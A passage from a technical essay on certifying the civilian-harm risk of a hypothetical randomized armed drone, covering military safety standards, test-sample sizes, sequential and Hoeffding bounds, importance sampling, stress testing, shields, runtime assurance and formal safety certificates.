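The standard doesn't fix the unit, which could be, for example, a flight hour, a missile firing or the life of one item. The drone's risk level depends on this choice. If the harm could be a death, a 0.0001 chance per mission is "remote" and the risk is serious. Over one drone's 500 missions, the 5% chance of harm is "probable" and the risk is high. Over the fleet's 10,000 missions, the 63% chance is "frequent". Programs have to document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which unit the engineers chose.

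The levels are also too coarse to replace a specific limit. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so a contractor could cut the drone's average risk from 0.0009 to 0.000002 per mission without changing the drone's level.

"Eliminated" is the closest match to the drone's zero list. The department reserves this level for hazards that can no longer occur, and doctrine, training and warnings alone are not enough to reach it. By the same standard, telling operators to keep the drone out of forbidden airspace would not justify a probability of zero, because the design itself would have to make entry impossible.

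### Whether the numbers feign precision

Critics can fairly object that numbers like these look more exact than anyone's knowledge. Wolfgang writes that failure rates of one in a million are almost impossible to verify, because testers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the weapons program would ever produce. *A Perfect Record*, a study of nuclear weapon risk, points out that analysts have little data on an event that has never happened, and that their assessments are subjective and may not adequately consider human error. Gladstone (2003), of Canada's defense headquarters, found the one-in-a-million requirement in four different areas of ammunition design, from fuzes to launch tubes. Separate calculations would be unlikely to produce the same round number each time, so the limits may owe something to convention.

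Weapons designers partly avoid the problem by putting two independent safety systems in series, as Wolfgang describes. If each fails at most once in a thousand times, both should fail together at most once in a million times, and the one-in-a-thousand rate is far easier to test. This works only if the systems are independent. If a single cause, such as a fire, disabled both in one case out of 10,000, the combined failure rate would be about a hundred times higher than planned.

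Software requirements are harder to write as probabilities. According to the Department of Defense, engineers can't estimate software's reliability as they do for hardware, or base its probability of failure on historical data. MIL-STD-882E instead ties the amount of checking to the possible harm and to how much control the software has. If software could kill someone and nothing else can intervene when it acts, engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

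For the drone, the objection is weak against the probability of route C, which testers can check by counting draws, but stronger against the 0.01 chance of harm on that route, which is an estimate. If the true chance were 0.03, the average risk and the risk over crowds would both triple. A buyer should say which numbers are design choices and which are estimates, and require a margin for the estimates. Going back to "minimizing civilian harm" would leave the same uncertainty, with no figure to challenge. The objection is much stronger against one in a billion, which is better understood as a design target than a measurement.

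### Whether the numbers license a quota of deaths

A limit of 0.0001 per mission allows an average of one harmful mission in 10,000. A critic would call this a quota because a contractor has no reason to do better once the drone meets the limit, and a commander may come to see a certain number of deaths as already approved. Gladstone opened with a related warning, from a book on how experts communicate risk, that the public cares most about harm to particular individuals. An average may be easier to accept because it doesn't identify anyone.

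The usual reply is that a limit is a maximum and doesn't permit anyone to cause harm up to that level. This is convincing only if the requirements also oblige the contractor to go lower where possible, as existing standards do. In MIL-STD-882E, the goal is always to eliminate a hazard if possible, and otherwise to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. MIL-STD-1316E sets no fixed limit on the rate at which fuzes function after launch but before they are a safe distance away, but it requires that rate to be "as low as practical" and consistent with the accepted risk.

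The drone's requirements need a similar line requiring the contractor to choose the policy with the lowest expected civilian harm among all those that meet the cap and the minimum entropy. The probability of route C would then fall from 0.2 to about 0.115, and the risk over crowds from 0.002 to 0.00115. Without this line, a contractor could keep the higher risk and still satisfy the contract, as the critic fears.

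Leaving out the number would not protect anyone, because the drone would still fly over crowds and officials could approve it without knowing how much harm to expect. If the number is stated, they have to accept a specific risk and can be held accountable for that decision. MIL-STD-882E requires the appropriate authority to accept known risks before people are exposed to them, and a representative of the system's users must formally agree when the risk is serious or high.

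But that representative speaks for the forces that use the weapon, while civilians near the patrol area bear much of the risk. The drone's owners choose route C because it makes their aircraft harder to ambush. A numerical limit can show how much risk this transfers to civilians, but it can't justify the transfer.

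## How many trials are needed, and what they can show

The drone's buyer wants 95% confidence that the drone harms civilians on no more than one mission in 10,000. Each trial is either a flight over dummies or a simulated mission, and testers count it as harmful if it would have hurt people on the ground.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each trial has a probability p of harm, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds in another. The chance that a single trial is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. If the drone passes only after n clean trials, this is also its chance of passing. The team wants a drone at the limit to pass with a probability of at most α, so it needs

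(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Harm rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 | about 2,370 |
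| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The 95% describes the test plan, not the chance that a drone that passed is safe. That chance also depends on how likely the drone was to be safe before testing.

The rule also fails many drones that meet the limit. With a limit of 0.01 and 299 trials, a drone whose true rate is 0.005 passes only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.001 passes 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a drone needs a true rate of about 0.00035, nearly thirty times lower than the limit. A contractor therefore has to make the drone much safer than the limit requires or pay for a longer test that allows a few harmful trials.

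Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation requires. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

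Simulation has since made it practical to establish moderate limits on failure rates, but not extreme ones. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulated episodes of a commercial self-driving truck in about 26 hours. At that speed, 29,956 episodes would take 16 days, but ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion per episode would take about 4,500 years.

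### Forcing the dangerous draw

Most of the 29,956 missions would reveal nothing about the drone's main danger, which is route C over a crowd. That combination comes up on 1% of missions, so the team would see it about 300 times. It could instead set up a crowded area every time and order the drone to fly C. After 299 clean flights, the team could exclude a harm rate of 0.01 or more on that branch (a combination of route and conditions). The branch's share of the average would then be at most

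0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This calculation assumes that the 299 flights are independent and that the test crowds resemble the ones the drone will meet. It also assumes that the drone flies C the same way whether it drew the route at random or was ordered to fly it. It relies on a forecast that crowds will appear on no more than 5% of missions. The software must also draw C with probability 0.2, which is easy to check because the drone doesn't have to fly. If the team runs the drawing software 100,000 times on the ground, it can measure the probability to within about 0.0025.

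The other branches make up 99% of missions and need their own evidence. The bound from the 299 flights already equals the whole allowance of 0.0001, so any harm elsewhere would put the drone over its limit. The team could make room by flying C over crowds 598 times without harm, which would halve that branch's bound. But if flights were also the only evidence for uncrowded areas, holding that branch's share to 0.0001 would take about 28,500 flights without harm, and the total would be back near 30,000. Forcing the draw saves flights only when other evidence covers the remaining branches, such as a map showing that nobody lives below or a proof from a model of the drone.

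Separate guarantees for several branches also require more trials than one guarantee for the average. There are six branches here, one for each of three routes in two kinds of area. If the team tests each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 30%. To keep that chance at 5%, the team can divide the allowed error by six, which raises the number of clean flights per branch from 299 to 477. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) shows for a simplified case, with all branches equally common and equally variable, that a separate guarantee for each branch multiplies the number of trials by at least the number of branches. A certificate that has to state the risk over crowds needs some of these separate guarantees, but probably not all six.

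### More scenarios or more seeds

Many requirements concern an average, such as the time the drone takes to reach its patrol area. Here the team has to divide its runs between scenarios and seeds. A scenario fixes the weather, traffic and enemy, while each new seed produces fresh draws within it. With N scenarios and M seeds in each, the variance of the measured mean is

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NM)

where σ_b is the standard deviation between scenarios and σ_w the standard deviation between seeds in the same scenario. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and the true one. If the team can afford a fixed number of runs, NM, the second term is fixed too. Only more scenarios can reduce the first.

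Suppose flight times vary by 10 minutes between scenarios and by 5 minutes between seeds, and the team has 1,000 runs.

| Scenarios | Seeds in each | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.17 |

With 50 scenarios and 20 seeds each, the team's 1,000 runs are only as precise as 62 runs in 62 different scenarios. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for tests of AI agents. When the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, 400 runs spread evenly over 100 tasks have a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread evenly over 10 tasks. Similarly, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), support for a claim that a robot hand can grasp unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects it tried, and extra attempts on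 the same objects add little.

Runs in the same scenario are correlated because they share its conditions. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, use a standard formula for the number of independent runs that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. For the flight times, ρ is 100/125, or 0.8, so 20 seeds in one scenario are equivalent to 1.23 independent runs. Even an unlimited number of seeds would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or 1.25, runs.

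Repeated runs of one scenario can also be mistaken for evidence about average performance across scenarios. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. For each problem they picked an answer from a pilot sample, then tested whether the model gave it more than half the time. Averaged over all the problems, the model gave the chosen answer no more than half the time. Yet when they ran the test on one problem at a time, with a nominal error rate of 5%, it came out positive on 24% of them. Many of these results were probably right about the individual problem, but none supported a claim about the model's average. In the same way, running a thousand seeds over one stretch of desert can show that the drone is safe there, but provides little evidence about its average risk.

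Repeated seeds are still necessary in some cases. The team has to run a particular situation many times to certify the risk in it. It also has to run at least some scenarios with two or more seeds to measure σ_w. Once it has used every available scenario, as can happen with a small set of recorded missions, more seeds are the only way to gain precision.

Cost matters as well, since a new layout on a test range may take days to build while another flight over it takes an hour. If a new scenario costs c_s and each run costs c_r, the best number of seeds per scenario is roughly

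M = (σ_w/σ_b) × √(c_s/c_r)

For the flight times, if setting up a scenario costs as much as 100 runs, this comes to five. Running two versions of the software on the same seeds also makes the difference between them easier to measure whenever their results tend to rise and fall together (Sharma, 2025, *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*).

### Stopping a test early

An ordinary test plan has a higher error rate if testers look at results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear, as they naturally want to. Suppose the team plans 299 flights of route C, all of which must be clean, but sees one harmful flight. It then continues to 473 flights, which would have been enough if the plan had allowed one harmful flight from the start. A drone with a true harmful-flight rate of 0.01 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

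A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score of the evidence. For route C over crowds, it could work as follows:

1. Before the first flight, the team sets the evidence to 1 and picks a harm rate that it hopes the drone achieves, say 0.002.
2. After each clean flight, it multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. This is the probability of a clean flight at the hoped-for rate, divided by the probability at the limit.
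3. After each harmful flight, it multiplies the evidence by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
4. The drone passes if the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20.

If the drone's true rate is exactly 0.01, the average multiplier is 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. In either case, the evidence does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the team checks it, according to a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939.

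If no flight causes harm, the drone passes after 373 flights, 74 more than under the fixed plan. In return, one harmful flight adds about 200 flights to the test instead of ending it. The zero-failure rule is the extreme version, in which the team hopes for a harm rate of exactly zero. Each clean flight then multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, so it passes 20 on flight 299, and any harmful flight reduces it to zero permanently.

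Robotics researchers now use tests of this kind to compare control policies, partly because their samples are so small. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, put the usual number of hardware runs at 20 to 30. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. These samples are far too small to test for rare harm, since 30 runs without harm rule out only harm rates above about 9.5%.

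*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of robot policies with a sequential test called N-SCORE. After each pair of runs, the test multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight chosen using only earlier runs. On five simulated tasks, the test used 598 runs where a fixed plan would have used 2,000. On five hardware tasks, it used 286 instead of 500. Much of the saving came from giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. In one simulated task, the best test that recorded only success or failure needed 77 runs per policy, while N-SCORE with partial credit needed 18. *AnyRank*, by Badithela and colleagues, extends the method to ranking several policies at once, which took up to 50% fewer hardware runs than other statistically rigorous methods.

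Savings this large are unlikely for the drone's harm limits. If a test records only whether harm occurred, a drone needs at least 29,956 missions without harm to pass against the 0.0001 limit. With fewer, a drone exactly at the limit would have more than a 5% chance of a clean record. A graded score, such as how close a weapon landed to the nearest dummy, could speed up a comparison between two drones, but testers could use it for certification only if they showed how near misses relate to harm.

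### Hoeffding bounds and CORE-RL

For scores that are not simply yes or no, testers can use Hoeffding's inequality. It requires independent trials and a score that cannot fall outside a known range from a to b. With confidence 1 − α, the true mean is at least

sample mean − (b − a) × √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

The team fixes the range before the test, runs n trials, averages the scores and subtracts the margin. Suppose the drone surveys an average of 80% of its patrol area over 1,000 missions. Because the share must lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.039, and the team can say with 95% confidence that the true mean is at least 76%. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this type for the share of a neural network's proposed controls that a safety filter accepts.

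Hoeffding's inequality is a poor tool for rare harm because its bound doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.01 takes 14,979 trials without harm using Hoeffding's inequality, but only 299 using the zero-failure rule. For a rate of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 150 million.

In *CORE-RL* (October 2026), GS, Ravi and colleagues used both kinds of bound to test control policies without seeing inside them, as a buyer might have to do with a contractor's software. They trained four policies for each of three simulated robots and ran 10,000 episodes per policy at each noise setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot missed its goal or broke its safety limit. They calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound from the number of failures. This bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the chosen confidence level, and it extends the zero-failure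 rule to any number of failures. A policy passed if the bound was at most 5%, with 90% confidence across all noise settings together.

Without noise, only two of the twelve policies passed. One simulated car failed in 4.6% of its episodes, under the limit, but was rejected because its bound was 5.1%. At a plain 90% confidence level, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed, but the joint guarantee covered nine noise settings, so each had to meet a stricter level. GS and colleagues also show that the number of episodes needed grows quickly as a policy's failure rate gets close to the limit. At a 5% limit and 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough, but a policy with 10 failures needs 306 episodes, and one with 100 failures needs 2,275.

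Their Hoeffding bounds were much less useful. One policy earned an average reward of 21.7, but the guaranteed minimum was −278, even after 10,000 episodes. The margin of 300 implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000, far wider than the rewards the robot normally earned. Assuming a narrower range would have given a tighter bound, but that bound would be valid only if the rewards could never fall outside the range.

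### Making rare harm common in simulation

The zero-failure rule can only show that a rate is below some limit. Estimating the rate takes even more trials, because the team has to see harm happen many times. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that an estimate with a 10% error takes about 100 times as many samples as seeing one event. For the drone's average rate of 0.0001, that is a million missions. A walking robot in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) failed in about 0.036% of runs, so seeing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

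Importance sampling reduces this number by making the dangerous cases common and then correcting for the change. For the drone, the steps are:

1. In the simulator, the team raises the share of crowded missions from 5% to 50% and the probability of route C from 0.2 to 0.8. Route C over a crowd now comes up on 40% of missions instead of 1%.
2. It runs 10,000 missions and records which ones cause harm.
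3. It gives each harmful mission a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the simulator. For C over a crowd, this is 0.01/0.4, or 0.025.
4. It adds up the weights and divides by 10,000.

The team can expect about 40 harmful missions, so the estimate is 40 × 0.025 / 10,000, or 0.0001, with a standard error of about 16% of that. With the real probabilities, 10,000 missions would produce an average of one harmful mission, and the standard error would be as large as the estimate.

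The danger is in the cases that the new probabilities make rarer. Suppose the remaining draws are split evenly between routes A and B. Route A, which crosses an uncrowded area, then falls from 47.5% of missions to 5%. If an unknown fault caused harm there once in 10,000 flights, the true average would be about 0.00015. The simulation would include only about 500 such flights and would miss the fault 95% of the time. In the other 5%, a single harmful flight would have a weight of 9.5 and push the estimate to about ten times its usual value. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that the method is right on average, but that it is hard to say how much confidence to place in an estimate from few simulations.

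*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) applied importance sampling to a machine's own random choices. The researchers used two small language models, which pick each word or part of a word at random from a calculated distribution. They altered the models' parameters until a chosen rare output became common, then reweighted the results. In one set of tests, on outputs with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to alter the models.

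Direct testing could hardly measure events this rare, but the estimates were rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of the estimates for the rarest outputs fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. The models' probabilities were also known exactly, as the drone's route probabilities are, but nobody knows the probability of each possible crowd or gust of wind that precisely.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

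Adaptive stress testing finds failures without estimating how often they happen. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), one of the method's best-known uses was on a prototype system for preventing midair collisions, where Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely flight paths that ended in a crash.

Warner and colleagues used it in 2026 on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. At each moment, a second program, the adversary, shifts the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle. The adversary learns by trial and error from a reward:

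- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of its shift, so unlikely shifts cost it more.
- If the episode ends in a collision, it pays no further penalty.
- If the episode ends without one, it pays a large penalty, which grows with the closest distance between the vehicles.

Over many episodes, the adversary learns to cause collisions using the most probable shifts it can find. The truck never collided in 2,000 episodes with ordinary random noise, but it collided in 94.6% of 300 episodes with the trained adversary.

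The 94.6% measures how effective the adversary is, not how often the truck would crash on a road. The search also tended to find the same pattern of failure, so Warner and colleagues tried another method, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far. This method caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 episodes, but the collisions were more varied and involved far more probable noise. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time whatever the planner did.

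For a randomized drone, the adversary could choose the draws as well as the disturbances. Picking route C would add ln(0.2), or −1.6, to its score, while picking A would add −0.7, so it would search first for failures that don't depend on an unlikely route. A team could use the search to find dangerous branches, then force those draws and count the failures to estimate how dangerous the branches are.

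### Where the numbers stop applying

Simulated trials can give a precise but wrong answer about the drone if the simulator is inaccurate. For example, if simulated people on the ground move out of the way faster than real people do, another million runs won't correct the error. Badithela and colleagues therefore use simulation to decide which robots to test first on hardware. A poor simulator then wastes some hardware runs, but the error guarantee still holds because it depends only on the hardware results. The drone's testers could likewise choose the branches in simulation and then certify them with real flights, at least where a few hundred flights are enough.

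Real flights are often less independent than the formulas assume. Robot trials may share a setup or an operator, as *Physical AI* notes, and in continuous operation one job can affect the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence between jobs. Suppose the drone's 299 flights take place on 13 days, 23 a day, and flights on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. They are then equivalent to about 93 independent flights, by the formula for correlated runs. As a rough guide, 93 clean flights rule out a harm rate of 3.2% or more, whereas 299 independent ones would rule out 1% or more.

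Conditions can also change after the test, and the failure rate can change with them. In one *CORE-RL* task, a policy failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise and in 38.9% with modest noise added to its sensor readings. Adding twice as much noise to its movements made almost no difference. Nobody could have predicted this from the noise-free result, however many episodes it included. An enemy who jams the drone's sensors would be deliberately changing the conditions in this way.

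A guarantee covers only the range of conditions that the testers sampled. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) verify controllers for a small quadrotor drone and a cart that balances a pole. They sample starting states at random from a defined region and certify each controller only for that region and the disturbances they simulated. Whenever they find a violation, they retrain the controller and verify it again on new samples, because tests that the old version passed don't carry over to the new one.

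A small gap in the test sample could matter for the armed drone. Suppose one mission in 1,000 passes near a kind of festival that no test included, and route C always harms someone there. If the drone takes route C with probability 0.2, the festivals alone would add 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.0002, to the average harm probability. That is twice the buyer's limit, even though no test flight harmed anyone.

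## Ruling actions out before the random choice is made

A festival that testing didn't cover is dangerous only because the drone can still randomly choose route C there. Designers can remove unacceptable actions first and have the system choose at random among the rest. Testers then have to show that the removal works, rather than measure how often a rare choice goes wrong.

### Dropping route C over crowds

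Suppose the drone's software checks for a crowd before the draw. If it finds one, it sets the probability of route C to zero and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.8. Route A then has a probability of 0.625 and route B 0.375. Both are harmless in this example, so the risk over crowds falls from 0.002 to zero. The entropy of the choice when a crowd is present also falls, from 1.49 to 0.95 bits.

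Averaged over all missions, entropy barely changes, from 1.49 to 1.46 bits, because only 5% of missions are over crowds. But on those missions, a single ambush team would guess the route correctly 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, which exceeds the buyer's cap. An even split between A and B meets the cap and has an entropy of 1 bit, so simple rescaling isn't the best choice.

The result also depends on what the software does with a forbidden draw. If it replaces every C with A, the drone flies A 70% of the time and the entropy is only 0.88 bits. If it draws again until it gets A or B, the probabilities are the same as after rescaling. A certificate should therefore give the probabilities that apply after the filter.

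### Calculating risk from a model

Route C causes harm directly, but a machine that makes many choices in a row can also take a harmless step into a position with no safe way out. Probabilistic model checking finds such steps. Engineers describe the machine and its surroundings as a set of states, with a probability for each move between them. They write the requirement in a formal language, for example that the probability of ever reaching a state with civilian harm is at most 0.002. A program such as PRISM then gives harmful states a value of 1 and states from which harm is impossible a value of 0. Every other state's value is the average of the values of the states that can follow it, weighted by the probability of each move. Solving these equations gives the probability of harm from the starting state. If the policy has not been chosen yet, the program can calculate the lowest and highest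 risk that any policy could produce. The answer has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the model. Each added detail also multiplies the number of states, so tracking ten altitudes makes the model ten times as large.

### Shields for learned policies

A shield is a filter between a policy and the machine that blocks or replaces actions that a model shows to be unsafe. It suits learned policies because nobody has to understand how the policy works. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the procedure:

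1. Engineers build a model and state what must not happen.
2. A program calculates the risk of every action in every state.
3. It forbids any action whose risk is above a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001.
4. At each step, the policy chooses only among the allowed actions.

In one test, a simulated machine had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The shield kept it a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depended on the threshold.

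With a stochastic policy, the shield has to change a distribution over actions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define shields that do this before the policy draws an action, including one that removes unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in the drone example. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that a shield should change a choice only when necessary. This condition matters for a randomized weapon because each needless change can make the weapon easier to predict.

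A threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a machine passes three points. At each of the first two it can take or avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and at the third the same risk is unavoidable. The total risk is 27.1% if the machine takes every risk and 19% if it avoids one. Under a limit of 20%, a risky choice at the second point is therefore acceptable only if the machine avoided the risk at the first. To guarantee a limit on the total, a shield needs a record of earlier choices and, for a stochastic policy, of their probabilities. Heck and colleagues also prove that replacing one safe shield with another during a run can allow an unsafe policy, so updates should wait until the run is over, for example when a drone has landed.

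All of this assumes a correct model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a range of plausible models from data and allows only policies that are safe under all of them. The guarantee holds with high confidence, and the range narrows as data accumulates. However, a machine can learn about an action's risk only by trying it, and an armed drone should do that in a simulator or on a test range.

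### Runtime assurance and a trusted fallback

A filter that acts before takeoff can't help if a crowd gathers after the drone has drawn route C. Runtime assurance can, because it monitors the machine throughout the flight. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to steer the system to a fail-safe condition, whatever algorithm is inside. For the drone, it could work like this:

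1. Before the flight, engineers define a safety boundary around any crowd and verify a fallback maneuver, such as turning for home.
2. In flight, a monitor regularly checks the drone's position, speed and condition.
3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback would still work if the drone carried on until the next check.
4. If it would not, the fallback takes control.

If the drone flies at 40 meters per second, needs 300 meters to turn and is checked once per second, the fallback must take over at least 340 meters from the boundary.

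The Department of Defense warns that defining a boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is a significant challenge. The monitor also needs computing power and must itself be verified. If the fallback is fixed, an enemy who can trigger it knows where a randomized drone will go next. Engineers could verify several fallback routes and let the drone pick one at random.

In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026), Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues repeat the model checking while the machine operates, and block the situations most likely to lead to failure. They tested the method on a simplified simulation of an autonomous ship, in 20 variants where unexpected conditions made a fixed controller break at least one safety limit. With their method, the ship met all the limits in 14 of the variants. But the limits were very loose. They allowed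 up to a 99% chance of having too little time to avoid a collision, and up to a 95% chance of a near collision, over the next 50 situations. The test shows that a ship could adapt in this way, but gives little evidence that it would be safe.

### Maximizing entropy within a formal specification

Shields and monitors correct a policy that somebody has already designed. The alternative is to build the exclusions into the optimization that produces the policy. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this in several steps:

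1. Designers write the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "never enter a red zone, and eventually reach the target and stay there".
2. A program translates the task into a checklist and combines it with the model of the machine. Each combined state records where the machine is and how much of the task it has done.
3. The program finds the set of states, B, in which the machine can stay forever and satisfy the task.
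4. Designers choose q, the minimum probability of reaching B, and usually a limit on the expected time. Without a time limit, the machine could often keep increasing its entropy by wandering.
5. The program finds the policy with the highest entropy that meets these conditions.

The last step resembles the 2006 optimization by Paruchuri and colleagues. Again, x(s,a) is the expected number of times that the machine takes action a in state s, and x(s) is its total over all actions. Let y(s,j) = Σₐ p(s,a,j) x(s,a) be the expected number of moves from s to j. The program then solves

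maximize −Σₛ Σⱼ y(s,j) log( y(s,j) / x(s) )

subject to the same balance between arrivals and departures, and to a probability of at least q of reaching B. Savas and colleagues proved that this problem is convex and that, contrary to the 2006 paper, so is the original one. Computers can therefore solve both efficiently, without the linear programs.

This formula measures the entropy of the whole path instead of each choice on its own, which can change which policy is best. Suppose one action leads to a fork with two further paths and another leads to a single path. Choosing with equal odds at each step makes the single path twice as likely as either of the others. Path entropy is highest when the policy takes the fork two times in three, so that each path has a probability of one third. Path entropy also includes randomness from the surroundings, such as wind, but that randomness is useful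 only if the enemy can't measure it.

Savas and colleagues also measured how restrictions affect a machine's unpredictability. They gave a simulated machine five tasks with the same time limit, each with one more compulsory checkpoint than the last. With each added checkpoint, the entropy fell and an observer needed fewer observations to predict the path. The drop was sharpest for the last two tasks, which forced the machine along an S-shaped path with little time to spare.

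Lowering q, the required probability of success, made the paths more random, because the program used the permitted failures to gain entropy. A weapons designer who set q at 0.998 should therefore expect a policy that uses most of the 0.2% allowance for failure if that makes the weapon less predictable. A specification that the policy must satisfy with probability 1 should prohibit actions that nobody would accept.

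### What recent certificates prove

Model checking requires probabilities that engineers often don't have. Some certificates instead use a barrier function, which gives every safe state a score of zero or more and every unsafe state a negative score. Engineers show that one step can never reduce the score by more than a fixed fraction, such as half. If the score starts at 4, it is at least 2 after one step and at least 1 after two, so it never becomes negative. For the drone, the score could be its distance from the edge of its assigned airspace.

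Proving this for every state and every gust of wind takes detailed knowledge of the machine, so researchers have looked for guarantees that rely on samples. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, December 2025) assumes that engineers know neither the machine's equations of motion nor the probabilities of disturbances. At a chosen confidence level, its method guarantees that most safe states are very likely to lead to another safe state one step later. "Most" means most of the safe region's volume, so a drone that spent much of its time in the uncovered part would get little protection.

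The guarantee also weakens quickly over time. On a ten-minute flight with one step per second, a 99% guarantee at each step would leave only a 0.24% guarantee for the whole flight, even if the drone were always in a covered state. To guarantee 99% for the flight, each step would need about 99.998%. Wu and colleagues consider it infeasible to ensure safety for every possible trajectory when so little is known, and they intend engineers to reapply the guarantee at each step.

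A later result, from Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, has no time limit but stronger assumptions. Engineers must know the equations of motion, which must be continuous, and the range of possible disturbances. Only the probabilities within that range may be unknown. The method first looks for a refuge, a region that no disturbance in the range can push the machine out of. It then uses sampled disturbances to certify starting states from which the machine reaches the refuge safely within K steps. With confidence 1 − δ, the machine stays safe forever with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^K, if the number of samples is at least

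(2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

Here ε is the allowed chance of failure per step, and m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05, m = 20 and K = 10, about 46,000 samples of disturbances, such as gusts, guarantee a 99% probability of safety. These samples cost far less than flights.

Inside the refuge, the guarantee holds for any sequence of disturbances within the range, including one an enemy chooses. Until the drone gets there, the guarantee requires the disturbances to be independent and follow the same distribution. An enemy who jams the drone at the worst moment would violate that assumption. Continuity is also easier to assume for the physics of flight than for the choice of route, where a slightly different random number can switch the drone from B to C.

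Certificates can also serve as shields. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) restricts a learning machine to a certified set of states and actions. It uses one batch of data to enlarge the set and another to certify it, so that the set is not tested on the data used to build it.

### When the drone misses a crowd

Removing route C over crowds works only if the drone recognizes a crowd. If its detector misses one crowd in ten, the risk over crowds is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.0002, which is a tenth of the original risk. If the detector never recognizes crowds under market awnings, the risk there is still 0.002.

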